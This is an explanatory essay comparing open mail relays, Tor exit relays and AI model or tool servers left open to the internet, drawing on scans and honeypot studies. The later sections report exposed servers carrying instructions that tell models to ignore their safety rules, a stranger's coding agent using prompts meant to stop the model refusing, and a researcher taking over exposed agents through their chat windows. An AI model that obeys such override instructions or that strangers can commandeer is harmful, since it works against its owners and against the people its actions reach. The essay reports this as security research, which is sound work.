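Separating the two kinds of traffic made it practical for internet providers to block home customers' outgoing connections on port 25, since those customers could still send mail through port 587. The block would stop spammers from skipping the relay and connecting from a home line straight to each recipient's server. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against messaging abuse, favoured such controls, partly because hijacked home computers gave spammers a "veil of anonymity". Tor blocks port 25 by default for a similar reason. Hutzler and colleagues made no recommendation for or against blocking, since it could also cut off travellers who logged in to their home server on port 25.

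Governments joined the effort late and mostly sent letters. Tech Monitor reported that in 2003 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, and several partners wrote to the administrators of 1,000 open relays. In January 2004 the FTC (2004) announced Operation Secure Your Server with 36 other agencies in 26 countries. The agencies had identified tens of thousands of owners or operators of servers that might be open, and sent them a letter, available in 21 languages, urging them to close any that were open. Some of the FTC's information was out of date. Edwards (2004), in *Operation 'Secure Your Server'*, reported receiving an FTC notice in May 2003 about a relay that had been closed a year before.

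By 2005 the FTC had moved on to infected home computers. According to BetaNews' *FTC Begins 'Operation Spam Zombies'* (2005), the agency wrote to more than 3,000 internet providers, advising them to block port 25 and limit how much mail a relay would pass.

### John Gilmore's open server

John Gilmore, a co-founder of the online civil liberties group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), kept an open relay on purpose. Poulsen (2001) reports in *Verio gags EFF founder over spam* that Gilmore's friends used it when they travelled, because their own providers' anti-spam measures stopped them from sending mail. Gilmore blocked spammers when he found them but admitted that some junk got through. In early 2001, someone complained about one such message to Verio, his internet provider, whose terms banned open relays. Gilmore refused to close the relay, and Verio blocked all outgoing mail from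 his network.

Gilmore compared the campaign to airport security checks and said that it "just infringes on the rights of the innocent". Julian Haight, the owner of SpamCop, which had passed on the complaint, replied that free speech gives nobody the right to enter another person's home to preach. But that argument does not apply to people whose ordinary mail the lists blocked because someone else had abused the same server.

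The evidence that blacklists often blocked legitimate mail is anecdotal but consistent. Patti Spicer wrote to McCullagh that AOL, then one of the largest providers, had begun returning all her messages to its users because her server was blacklisted for spamming. She checked the server and found neither an open relay nor a spammer. Strauser describes list operators who blacklisted whole ranges of addresses to catch a few offenders, and others who defended this because it put more pressure on the administrators. The EFF (2004) argued that spam blocking threatened noncommercial mailing lists whose members had asked to receive them.

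Gilmore proposed a test: "No anti-spam measure should ever block a non-spam message." Simpson objected that a provider could meet it only by judging each message by its content, which ought to worry a civil libertarian more than a technical check of the server. I think that is a good answer to the test, because the relay check doesn't require reading anyone's mail, but it doesn't resolve the complaint itself. Several correspondents also argued that a server's owner may refuse any mail. But, as Jim Warren pointed out, the customers of such a server often don't know which legitimate messages they have missed.

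Gilmore also tried to make the relay useless to spammers without closing it. *EFF whitepaper* (Tom (UnitedLayer), 2004), a post on a network operators' mailing list, describes a very old machine with deliberate delays and some spam filtering, which would struggle to pass more than one message a minute, or 1,440 a day. This limits abuse without requiring a credential, but it delays friends as well as spammers. Some abuse still got through, as Spam Resource found reports of spam through the server in 2002 and again in 2006. By then Gilmore's original reason for keeping the relay open had weakened, because travellers could log in to their own provider's server from anywhere.

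### Counting open relays

The best series of measurements comes from the Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association for internet mail companies. *Allowing Relaying in SMTP* (Hoffman, 2002) explains the method. The Consortium identified the servers that handled mail for the addresses on its own mailing lists and picked 500 at random. A program then connected to each server as an outsider and tried to send a message through it back to the Consortium. A server counted as an open relay only if the message arrived.

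| Round | Refused at the recipient step | Delivered the stranger's message |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 36.4% | 51.8% |
| July 1998 | 52.0% | 36.4% |
| July 1999 | 71.0% | 17.6% |
| January 2001 | 81.4% | 6.4% |
| August 2002 | 90.8% | 0.4% (2 servers) |

In the last round, 16 servers accepted the message but only two delivered it, so a test that relied on the servers' replies would have counted eight times as many open relays. Two out of 500 is a small sample of open relays, and the true share could have been as high as about 1.4%. Even so, the fall since 1998 is far too large to be due to chance.

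LinuxSecurity reports a similar trend in data from the security firm NTA Monitor, which found 91% of the UK servers it tested in 1997 open to relay abuse, but only 1% in a later survey of corporate mail servers.

Both surveys looked at servers that organisations knew they had. When the Consortium published its first results, network operators objected in the thread *IMC Update for February, 1998* (1998) that its sample of 500 servers was tiny and missed the many ordinary workstations that would also relay mail. They seem to have been right about the workstations. Spamhaus puts the number of active open relays at 200,000 to 250,000 in 2002, the year the Consortium found hardly any. A low rate of open relays among well-kept servers is compatible with a large number of them on neglected machines.

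### Where the spam went

Hoffman noted that a typical user was receiving significantly more spam in August 2002 than 18 months earlier, although the share of mail servers that were open relays had fallen from over 6% to under 1%. Lindberg had expected that if 99% of servers refused to relay, spammers would find the remaining 1% or connect directly to each recipient's server, which would cost them more.

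According to Spamhaus, spammers moved during 2003 to open proxies, which pass on any kind of traffic, and then to home computers they had infected with viruses. ORDB closed in December 2006. Redmond Channel Partner's *Open Relay Database Ceases As Spammers Evolve* reports that ORDB still listed about 225,000 open relays, and that the Danish volunteers running it did not think it was worth adding infected computers, which other lists already covered. John Levine, a co-author of a book on fighting spam, said there were far more infected computers than there had ever been open relays.

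So spammers still had open relays to use when they moved to infected computers. They probably moved because blocklists had made the known relays much less useful, since many recipients refused mail from them, and because infected computers were more plentiful and harder to list. The move also shifted the harm to the owners of those computers, who were mostly households, and a virus can harm a computer's owner in worse ways than by sending spam.

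Some spammers never stopped looking for open relays. When Anderson (2005) claimed on a mailing list that relay abuse had almost ended, Tony Finch of the University of Cambridge replied that its mail servers received 2,000 to 4,000 relay attempts a day. Anderson still maintained that open relays had never had anything to do with spam. Word to the Wise's *Open relays* (2013) describes a decoy server that looked like an open relay but delivered nothing. It recorded more than 100,000 attempts in March 2010. In a typical test, a spammer tried to send a message through the server to 21 Yahoo addresses, with the server's own address in the subject line so that any copy that arrived would identify a working relay.

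Spamhaus added about 4,000 open relays to its list in 2012 and 2013. Most of the new ones had correctly configured mail servers behind badly configured security equipment. A firewall, for example, might replace the address of every incoming connection with its own address inside the network. The mail server still ran Lindberg's check, but the check relied only on that false address, so the server treated outside senders as local users and forwarded their messages.

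More recently, Spamhaus' *Don't allow your network to pollute the internet* describes the port 25 problem as bigger than ever. Infected phones and other devices send spam through internet addresses that many customers share, and the page lists well-known providers that had left the port open, including AT&T and Virgin Media.

### Did closing the relays reduce spam?

In September 2010, network operators argued on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list about whether closing open relays had worked. Brett Frankenberger accepted that less spam went through open relays than ten years earlier, but said that the aim had been to reduce spam overall and that there was certainly no less of it. Supporters of closure could say that there would otherwise have been even more spam, but he thought they had no real evidence for that.

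Patrick Gilmore (2010), who is not the Gilmore with the open server, answered in *ISP port blocking practice* that there was "vast evidence" and suggested opening a mail server, waiting a couple of days and seeing what happens. Records from decoy servers show that spammers would use it. But the experiment would show only that spammers use an open server when most others are closed, not whether they would send more spam in total or just send less by another route.

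Patrick Gilmore also compared open relays to a weakness that attackers had once used to flood networks with traffic. Attackers had stopped using that method too, but nobody proposed bringing the weakness back. This is a good reason to keep relays closed now that closure causes few problems, though it doesn't show how much spam closure prevented. Bush (2010), in *ISP port blocking practice*, thought that spam had dipped each time spammers lost a route and had to find another, and guessed that reopening everything would increase it "a bit". Bush suspected that the real limit on spam was the number of computers that spammers could infect.

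The surveys don't support Hoffman's bolder conclusion, from 2002, that the amount of spam is not related to the number of open relays. They show spam rising as the number of open relays fell, but over the same few years millions of people came online and sending mail became cheaper, so spam might have risen even faster had the relays stayed open. The number of relays may also have mattered little until almost none were left, since 200,000 relays passing just 10,000 messages a day each could together send two billion. Measuring the effect would have required comparing total spam in similar conditions with and without open relays, and nobody in this dispute cited such a comparison.

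The local benefits of closing relays are much better established. Owners who closed a relay stopped paying to deliver other people's advertisements and got off the blocklists. Simpson reported that the blocklists also cut the network's costs of receiving mail. These benefits did not depend on whether the total amount of spam worldwide fell.

### What closure did not require

People can send email without identifying themselves to the recipient. Hutzler and colleagues describe internet mail as a system in which people exchange messages without prior arrangement, and servers can pass those messages along without confirming the sender's identity. A sender logs in only to their own provider's server. The provider knows the account, which may be in an invented name, and the recipient's server never receives the password. Two strangers can still write to each other because each has a server that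 handles mail on their behalf.

Klensin and Murchison (2026) confirm in *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* that SMTP itself still has no built-in authentication. Later additions called SPF, DKIM and DMARC let a receiving server check whether a message comes from a server that its stated domain has authorised, or whether the domain takes responsibility for it. These checks generally identify an organisation, so if one customer of a large mail company sends spam, the company has to work out which customer sent it.

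People who run their own mail servers carry more of the burden. Klensin and Murchison note that a receiving server may refuse mail from a computer whose stated name does not match its address in the Domain Name System. In 2020 John Gilmore was still running the server that Verio had blocked. In *Update on filtered list posts* (Gilmore, 2020), he complained that spam filter operators answer to nobody for the legitimate mail they stop. He blamed the filters more than the spam for making a mail server harder to run than it was in the 1990s.

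## Tor and the anonymous remailers

People can send email under an invented name, but their mail provider still knows which account sent it. Tor is the best-known anonymity network, a group of computers that pass on users' traffic so that no single one can connect a person with what they send or read. Its design draws heavily on anonymous remailers, servers that removed the sender's details from an email before forwarding it.

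### The remailer that kept a list

Johan Helsingius ran the most famous remailer, anon.penet.fi, on a computer in Finland from 1993. The server replaced each sender's name and address with a numbered address and forwarded any replies to the sender. To forward them, it had to keep a table matching every number to a real email address.

In 1995 the Church of Scientology complained that a user had posted material taken from its computers, and Finnish police obtained that user's address from Helsingius. In August 1996 a Finnish court ordered him to disclose user information in another case involving the Church, and he closed the service, which several hundred thousand people had used. Helsingius wanted to protect his users, but he alone held the table of their addresses and could not refuse a court order. The service also depended on his willingness to keep running it.

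The proxies that Brave and DuckDuckGo place between their users and an AI model also have a single operator. They don't need a lasting table, because the model's answer returns over the still-open connection. If the companies keep no logs, as they say, they have much less to hand over than Helsingius did. But users have to trust them, and a court might order them to start keeping logs. *Tor* (Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson, 2004), the paper that introduced the network, reports that a German court forced another anonymity service, the Java Anon Proxy, to add a backdoor.

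The cryptographer David Chaum had already proposed a way to avoid depending on one operator. The sender wraps a message in several layers of encryption and sends it through a chain of servers called mixes. Each mix removes a layer from the messages it receives, holds them for a while, and forwards them in a different order. Later remailers such as Mixmaster worked this way. The delays make it hard to match incoming messages with outgoing ones, but also make the method far too slow for browsing the web.

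### Three relays and three layers

Tor keeps the remailers' layers of encryption but drops their deliberate delays. Suppose Alice wants to read a newspaper's website without revealing her internet address to the newspaper or what she is reading to her internet provider. Her Tor software downloads a signed list of relays, which are computers that volunteers run, and chooses three to form a circuit: an entry relay, a middle relay and an exit relay.

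The software first connects to the entry relay and agrees on a secret key with it. The relay has to prove that it is the one on the list, but Alice doesn't have to identify herself. The software then agrees on a second key with the middle relay, communicating through the entry relay, and a third key with the exit relay, communicating through the first two. The entry relay carries the messages that set up the later keys but cannot work out the keys from them.

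When Alice asks for the newspaper's front page, her software encrypts the request with the exit relay's key, then the middle relay's, then the entry relay's. The entry and middle relays each remove one layer and pass on the rest. The exit relay removes the last layer, finds the newspaper's address and opens an ordinary connection to it. Each relay adds a layer to the reply, and Alice's software removes all three.

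| Computer | Sees Alice's internet address | Sees that the newspaper is the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's internet provider | Yes | No, only that she is using Tor |
| Entry relay | Yes | No |
| Middle relay | No | No |
| Exit relay | No | Yes |
| The newspaper | No, it sees the exit relay's address | Yes |

Police who seize one relay therefore don't get the equivalent of Helsingius's table. The relays also delete a circuit's keys after use, so nobody can later force their operators to decrypt old traffic.

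Tor cannot hide Alice's identity from the newspaper if she signs in under her own name, and the exit relay can read anything she sends over an unencrypted connection. Because Tor passes traffic on quickly, someone who can watch both ends of a circuit can match the traffic at each end by its timing. Dingledine and colleagues calculate that an attacker who runs *m* of the network's *N* relays can do this to at most (*m*/*N*)² of the traffic, so running a tenth of the relays would expose about 1%. An attacker could expose more by running relays that attract more than their share of users.

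### What an exit relay agrees to carry

If Alice attacked the newspaper's website, the site's logs would contain the exit relay's address, and the newspaper would probably complain to the volunteer who runs the relay. Volunteers can also be arrested. In April 2017 Russian police arrested Dmitry Bogatov, a mathematics teacher who ran an exit relay, over posts calling for unrest that came from the relay's address. The authorities dropped the case the following year.

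Because the volunteers take this risk, Tor lets them choose what to carry. Each relay has an exit policy, a list of the addresses and ports it will or won't connect to. Relays publish their policies, and users' software avoids exits that would refuse the destination. According to the Tor Project's *How to contribute bandwidth to Tor safely*, an operator can also refuse all outside connections and carry traffic only between other relays. The maintainer of an exit relay run by the University of Michigan offers, on the relay's notice page, to consider blocking a service if someone complains that Tor users are abusing it.

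The Tor Project's *Which ports are allowed by default on Tor exit relays?* gives the policy that applies unless an operator changes it. The policy rejects port 25, which mail servers use to send mail to each other, along with the port for newsgroups and several that attackers or file-sharing programs commonly use. It accepts everything else, including port 587, so a Tor user can still send email by logging in to a mail provider but can't deliver it directly to the recipient's server.

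Paul Syverson, one of Tor's designers, thought that Tor would be an inefficient way to send spam even with port 25 open. *Tor and Thunderbird* (Perry, 2007) quotes a message in which he explained that the designers adopted the rule so they could say that Tor did not carry spam, since people would certainly raise the subject. They also worried about the load on the network.

Open mail relays also hid their users, but by accident. Most relay owners had never agreed to carry strangers' mail, whereas a Tor exit operator chooses to run an exit and can restrict the traffic it carries. A mail relay could also turn a spammer's single message into thousands of copies. The Tor Project points out that Tor does not multiply traffic this way, because a user has to send in a byte for every byte that comes out.

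Tor shows that a service can withhold a capability from all its users without knowing who they are. But the exit policies that relay operators set can only distinguish between addresses and ports. Reading an article, guessing a password and posting an advertisement in a comment section all use the same web ports, so an operator who closed those ports to prevent abuse would also stop users from reading news sites.

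In *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking* (2017), Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues tested whether stricter exit policies reduce complaints and blocklisting. They ran ten exit relays of different sizes, six with the default policy and four with a much narrower one. The narrower policy made no significant difference to either outcome. The experiment was small, but a comparison of thousands of other exits gave the same result. The likely reason is that nearly 99% of connections through the narrower exits were web traffic, which is where most of the abuse occurs.

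A company that runs an AI agent can restrict use more precisely than a Tor exit operator can, because it can usually see whether a tool call opens a page or submits a form. It could let anonymous users open pages but not submit forms.

### How much of the traffic is abusive?

In March 2016 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attacks, wrote in *The Trouble with Tor* that 94% of the requests it received through Tor were malicious. He meant automated requests designed to harm Cloudflare's customers, such as comment spam, searches for security flaws and attempts to guess logins. He added that about 18% of the world's email spam began with a program that used Tor to collect addresses from websites. If that is right, blocking port 25 kept spammers from sending email through Tor but did not stop them from using it to collect addresses.

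In *The Trouble with CloudFlare*, the Tor Project called the 94% figure unlikely and asked how Cloudflare had arrived at it. The Tor Project suspected that Cloudflare counted all traffic from an address as malicious if the address had ever sent spam. That method would be badly misleading for an exit relay, which thousands of people may share. Prince's post doesn't describe Cloudflare's method in enough detail to confirm or rule this out.

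Even if the figure is correct, it counts requests, not people. If 99 people each load 100 pages and one person runs a scanner that makes 155,000 requests, 94% of the requests are malicious even though 99% of the people are harmless. Singh and colleagues cite findings by Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, that a request from Tor was 30 times as likely to be an attack as one from elsewhere, but that Tor users were as likely as anyone else to buy something.

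Other security companies' estimates, which Singh and colleagues collected, vary enormously.

| Company | What it measured | Tor | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Share of requests that were malicious | 94% | None given |
| Distil Networks | Share of requests that were malicious | 48% | 38% outside Tor |
| Imperva Incapsula | Share of attack sessions, leaving out well-known attackers | 6.78% | 5.45% from Ireland |

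These companies sell protection against abusive traffic and each defines it differently, so none of their figures reliably measures abuse on Tor as a whole. The companies do agree that Tor carries a disproportionate amount of it.

Singh and colleagues used complaints instead, since a complaint at least shows that the traffic bothered someone. They obtained about three million complaint emails sent to exit operators from 2010 onwards. Copyright accounted for 99.7% of those sent to the largest group, Torservers.net, and a single address sent more than a million. Of the 8,370 complaints about other things, 38% concerned network abuse such as floods of traffic, 26% attempts to break into accounts or systems, 14% automated scanning and 9% spam. Only 1% concerned threats or other harassment.

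The researchers also compared complaints with the estimated number of users for four groups of exits, not including Torservers.net. Their own exits had the highest rate, at about 182 complaints a day per 100,000 users, while one older exit had a rate below one. Complaints undercount abuse, since one email can describe thousands of login attempts and many victims never complain. Still, nearly 90% of the non-copyright complaints involved large-scale abuse, which a limit on volume could reduce without identifying anyone.

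### Who visits hidden sites

Some websites, called hidden services or onion sites, are reachable only inside Tor, so visits to them never pass through an exit relay. Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020), in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network*, used data from entry relays to estimate how many Tor users visit these sites. They treated such visits as probably malicious and other use of Tor as probably benign. On an average day, about 6.7% of users visited onion sites. The share was about 7.8% in politically free countries and 4.8% in unfree ones.

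In *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, Lindner defends the classification by citing earlier studies that found much of the traffic to hidden sites went to drug markets and child abuse images. A later paper, *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*, reviews some of that evidence. A 2013 survey found child sexual abuse material on 206 of 1,171 hidden sites, and studies of visits found that those sites were the most popular.

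When the paper appeared, the Tor Project objected that news organisations and Facebook also run onion sites, so a visit is not evidence of wrongdoing. The paper may undercount harmful use by more than it overcounts it, because every attack on an ordinary website leaves Tor through an exit relay, and the paper's method counts that traffic as benign, including the spammers and scanners in the Cloudflare dispute. The 6.7% is best read as an estimate of how many people visit onion sites, and it can't be compared with Cloudflare's 94%, which measures a different kind of traffic.

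The difference between free and unfree countries is easier to accept. People who live under censorship have more reason to use Tor for ordinary news and social media, so a smaller share of them would visit hidden sites. The paper also suggests that free countries, which host most of Tor's relays, plausibly suffer more of the harm. That is harder to infer, because a visitor to an abusive site may live in a different country from the victim.

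### The destination's right to refuse

Tor publishes the addresses of its exit relays, and the Tor Project's *Changes to the Tor Exit List Service* explains that the list exists partly to help websites block Tor accurately. US-CERT, the American government's cybersecurity team, recommends the same list to organisations that want to detect Tor traffic on their networks. A website can't find out who a Tor user is, but it can easily detect that they are using Tor and turn them away.

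Tor hides its users' identities, but websites can still refuse to serve them, and refusing doesn't reveal who they are. Critics and defenders of anonymity often argue as if it came with a right to be served. A company whose AI agents act from its own computers could give websites the same choice by publishing the agents' IP addresses.

Many destinations refuse Tor traffic. In early 2017, according to Singh and colleagues, 88% of Tor exits were on at least one commercial blocklist that reacts to abuse, compared with 69% of the addresses of HideMyAss, a commercial service that also hides its users' addresses, and 0.3% of a large university's. Some other lists added many exits as a matter of policy, without waiting for abuse. One listed the researchers' ten new relays within three hours of their launch. When the researchers loaded the front pages of 500 popular websites through Tor, about 20%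 of attempts met a block or an extra hurdle, such as a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. On sites where they could test logging in, the rate rose from 17% to almost 25%.

Prince wrote that most site owners who discussed the matter would prefer to block Tor. Cloudflare let them make Tor visitors solve a puzzle but did not let self-service customers block Tor completely. Prince acknowledged that this inconvenienced innocent people. The Tor Project replied that the puzzles amounted to blocking, especially for people who paid for internet access by the minute. Cloudflare later introduced an onion service, one of the remedies Prince had suggested.

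The Tor Project's *How to block or restrict Tor users from accessing your service* recommends restricting what Tor users can do before blocking them entirely. A site might let them read freely but require an account to post. The page also describes how the chat network Freenode dealt with a group of abusers who were joining conversations and taking them over. Freenode labelled everyone who came through Tor as an anonymous user, so the abusers could no longer blend in and moved to open proxies and hijacked computers. This ended the abuse through Tor without banning anyone, but the abusers continued elsewhere, as the spammers did when mail relays closed.

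### What Wikipedia turned away

Websites can see abuse from Tor more easily than the contributions they lose by blocking it. Wikipedia offers a rare chance to estimate those lost contributions. It lets people edit without an account and credits those edits to their internet addresses. It has tried to block Tor since at least 2005, but the block worked badly until late 2013. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (Tran, Hill and colleagues, 2019) found 11,363 edits to the English Wikipedia that had come through Tor between 2007 and 2018.

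They compared these with equal numbers of edits, made in the same months, by three other groups: people without accounts who used ordinary connections, people making their first edit from a new account, and account holders who had edited before. They counted how often other editors undid, or reverted, each group's work. Four people also judged a sample of edits from each group without knowing who had made them.

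| | Tor users | No account, ordinary connection | First edit from a new account | Established account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article edits that others reverted, to 2013 | 41.1% | 30.3% | 35.2% | 5.5% |
| Edits that survived, leaving out those that undid someone else's work | 63.8% | 70.9% | 64.7% | 96.9% |
| Edits that the judges considered not damaging | 70.1% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 92.7% |

The judges rated Tor users' edits about as highly as those of other people without accounts and slightly higher than those of newcomers with accounts. Some of the reverts may reflect suspicion of Tor and not the quality of the edits, since 162 of the 2,124 reverts that gave a reason mentioned something like a proxy or a ban. Another study, *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019), examined Tor edits closely and also found that many followed Wikipedia's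 norms. Tor users wrote more than others about politics, technology and religion, topics on which people might have good reasons to hide their identity.

The clearest gap in the table is between established accounts and everyone else. Newcomers' first edits from a registered account were no better than Tor users'. Established editors did much better, partly because they had learned the site's rules and partly, no doubt, because people whose edits keep getting reverted tend to leave.

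Tor users behaved worse in one respect. Wikipedia bars editors from undoing other people's changes to a page more than three times in a day. The researchers found 30 clear violations by single Tor addresses, and 102 possible ones when they allowed for people who switched exits to avoid detection. They found 13 in the three comparison groups combined, though they had to search those groups somewhat differently. The rule is difficult to enforce against Tor users because it depends on recognising when edits come from the same person.

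The edits in the study came from people who got past the block on Tor, so they may not resemble the edits Wikipedia would receive if it lifted the block. Most people who see the refusal message probably give up, and those who persist may include committed volunteers and banned editors with a grudge. Tran and colleagues nevertheless judged that the benefits of admitting Tor users might outweigh the harm. They suggested safeguards such as Nymble, which lets a website ban an anonymous user without learning who they are.

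## AI servers left open to everyone

An exposed server is an AI or tool server that anyone on the internet can use without a credential, usually because its owner made a mistake. Many people who run AI models on their own computers accidentally let strangers use them, as the owners of open mail relays did, whereas the volunteers who run Tor exits choose to carry strangers' traffic.

Login-free services such as Duck.ai also let strangers use AI models, but DuckDuckGo does so on purpose. It chooses the models and tools, and it can filter requests, limit how many each visitor sends and decide what to log. The owner of an exposed server usually does none of this, because they don't know strangers are using it.

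Internet scans count open servers but can't show whether the owners meant to open them. Some owners open a server deliberately, as John Gilmore did with his mail relay.

### How a server ends up open

Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, accepts requests only from the computer it runs on unless the owner changes a setting. An owner might change it to reach the model from a laptop in another room. Ollama has no built-in password protection, so unless a firewall blocks outside connections, anyone on the internet can reach the model too.

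LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to models from many companies, is easier to expose. According to Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent*, it accepts outside connections by default and checks for a key only if the owner has set one. A stranger who finds such a server may be able to use commercial models on the owner's account.

The first version of the Model Context Protocol had no login mechanism either. A March 2025 revision added an optional one based on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to their account on another without handing over a password. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, from the cloud security company Wiz, reports that nearly all the exposed servers it found still used the original version. But *MCP Servers on the Internet*, from the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that 89% of the open servers it found used the March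 2025 version. If Censys is right, most of these servers' owners could have required a login and did not.

### Borrowing a model

In January 2026 SentinelLABS, the research team of a security company, published *Silent Brothers*, a count of open Ollama servers that it had made with Censys. Scans over 293 days found 175,108 servers in 130 countries.

Far fewer servers are open on any one day. The scans found 36% of the servers only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for 76% of all sightings. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) found nearly 20,000 open Ollama servers listed on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. It also cites another team's count of 152,137 over 362 days.

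Most of these servers run small models. The most common size is 8 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and most owners use compressed versions that fit in an ordinary computer's memory. At least 201 servers had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules.

More than 48% of the servers advertise tool use, which means only that their models can produce tool calls. SentinelLABS takes this as a sign that the owners have connected the servers to outside software, but a server can advertise tool use with no tools attached. Whoever sends a prompt to Ollama can include a list of tools, which the sender's own software then runs. Some owners have no doubt built applications that connect the model to their files or accounts, but the tool-use label doesn't show which owners have done so, or whether the tools could do harm.

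A stranger running an agent on someone else's Ollama server can therefore use the model but usually has to supply the tools. The agent then acts from the stranger's own computer, so the websites it visits receive the stranger's IP address. SentinelLABS warns that attackers could route malicious traffic through exposed servers in people's homes, because websites tend to trust home IP addresses. That would work only on servers with software that makes connections on a visitor's behalf.

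### Borrowing the tools

A stranger can connect their own AI model to an exposed MCP server and use its tools. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the protocol's opening message to 28,715 possible servers and confirmed that 7,973 were live. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication, 29% required a fixed key, and 30% used OAuth.

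Other studies give more alarming figures, but they measure something else. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a key. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) found that automated scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct.

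Some tools are harmless to leave public. The owner of a recipe tool, for example, loses very little when a stranger uses it. Censys found 12,520 open MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. They included 388 that gathered news, 20 that looked up food and recipes, and dozens named "weather".

Censys found that 687 services advertised control over a computer, and about 90 had tools with names such as "run_command". It did not call any of the tools, so it does not know how many worked. It concluded that one server, which appeared to hand out a company's API keys, was most likely a decoy.

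Wiz called the servers' tools, except those that could change or delete something. About 70% of exposed servers listed all their tools to an anonymous caller, 42% returned real data, and 10% gave access to a sensitive system. One server returned a named person's retirement-account balance. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone search more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

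The 10% figure is probably the best available guide to what share of exposed tool servers could do serious harm. But it comes from a company that sells protection against the problem, and it may not hold for hobbyists' computers because it describes organisations' cloud systems.

Some people expose a whole agent to the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted more than 21,000 reachable installations of OpenClaw, an agent that people run themselves, on 31 January 2026. A reachable installation may still refuse a stranger's orders, but MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, describes a security researcher who found hundreds of open control interfaces that month. The researcher could read the stored credentials for the owners' connected applications. By typing into the chat window, the researcher also got agents to use their skills and gained full control of the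 isolated environment in which they ran. The model, tools, credentials and internet address all belonged to the owner, so outsiders would have had good reason to blame the owner for whatever the agent did.

### What visitors do with an open server

Researchers study the people who look for open servers by setting up honeypots, decoy servers that record what strangers send. Elzer and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, ran four decoys for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. Each responded like an open Ollama server but had no model behind it. The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

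| What visitors tried to do | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Find out the server's version or which models it had | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Send input to a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Download, create, upload or delete models | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Even the prompts were mostly tests. More than half were simple arithmetic, such as seven times eight, which a visitor can use to check whether a model is working. Only 51 were requests for computer code, and 19 were requests for something plainly harmful, such as instructions for making a drug. In a few chats the visitor offered the model tools for looking up the weather or reading and writing files, as someone setting up an agent would. The researchers did not see anyone use the decoys to attack a third party.

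Many people are evidently looking for open model servers, but these results suggest that few yet run agents on them. The study may understate the demand for agents, because a visitor who gave a decoy a real task would have got a stock reply and probably left. It may also overstate hostile interest, since Shodan, Censys and academic researchers routinely scan the whole internet.

Other decoys attracted similar visitors. GreyNoise's *Threat actors actively targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of them in eleven days, asking trivial questions to find out which of more than 73 models would answer. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, interprets such questions as a search for models to use, not necessarily to exploit. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy on a Raspberry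 Pi, a small, cheap computer. Shodan found it within three hours, and it handled more than 113,000 requests in a month. About 23% of the requests were attempts to find or exploit AI capabilities.

Some visitors do run agents. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs recorded three operators who connected their own agents to its decoys. One had pointed an automated hacking agent at a French auction site before Zenity blocked the attempt. Another had attached 150 hacking tools but had not chosen a target. The third used a coding agent with instructions meant to stop the model from refusing. All three wanted only a free model. These cases don't show how often this happens.

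### Selling access to other people's servers

Some of the people searching for open servers appear to be doing so commercially. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) recorded 35,000 sessions on decoys run by their employer, Pillar Security, in December 2025 and January 2026. They traced some of the testing to an online marketplace that sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below the usual price. The marketplace's tests typically came two to eight hours after a public scan of the same servers.

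Data from a second company, GreyNoise, partly support this account, because one of the two busy addresses it recorded belongs to the block that Cohen and Fogel linked to the marketplace.

The evidence links the marketplace to people testing exposed servers, but it doesn't show that customers' requests ended up on those servers. An open Ollama server running a small model can't supply a leading commercial model, so a seller would need something else, such as a stolen key or an open LiteLLM server connected to a paying customer's account. GreyNoise thinks the two addresses it observed were looking for misconfigured servers like that.

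A dishonest seller could also pass off a small model as a better one. Elzer and colleagues recorded 172 instructions telling the model to pretend to be a stronger model, such as GLM-5.2. Resale would explain these instructions, but the researchers don't know who sent them or why.

### Relay, exit, exposed server and hosted agent

An exposed AI server and a login-free agent hosted by a company each have something in common with both an open relay and a Tor exit.

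| | Open mail relay | Tor exit relay | Exposed AI server | Login-free hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the operator agreed to serve strangers? | Usually not | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Who pays? | The relay's owner and the recipients' mail providers | The volunteer | The server's owner | The provider |
| Whose address does the target see? | The relay's | The exit's | The stranger's if only the model is borrowed; the server's if its own tools make the connection | The provider's for a cloud agent; the user's for an agent in the user's browser |
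| What control is there over content? | Usually none | None beyond refusing certain addresses and ports | Only the model's own refusals, which a stranger may get around | The provider can screen requests and actions |
| What limits its abilities? | It can only send mail | The exit policy | The size of the model and the tools attached to it | The tools and quotas that the provider sets |
| How easily can a user replace one that closes? | Easily, while many others remain open | Automatically, because Tor's software picks another | Easily for a small model, less so for an unusual tool | With difficulty, because few companies offer one |

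Exposed servers resemble open relays from the owners' side. In both cases the owner pays for strangers' use, often without noticing, and can stop it with a small change in settings that barely affects honest users. Makers of mail software did much to close relays by changing their default settings. Ollama already accepts only local connections by default, but its makers could also require a password whenever an owner opens it to outside connections.

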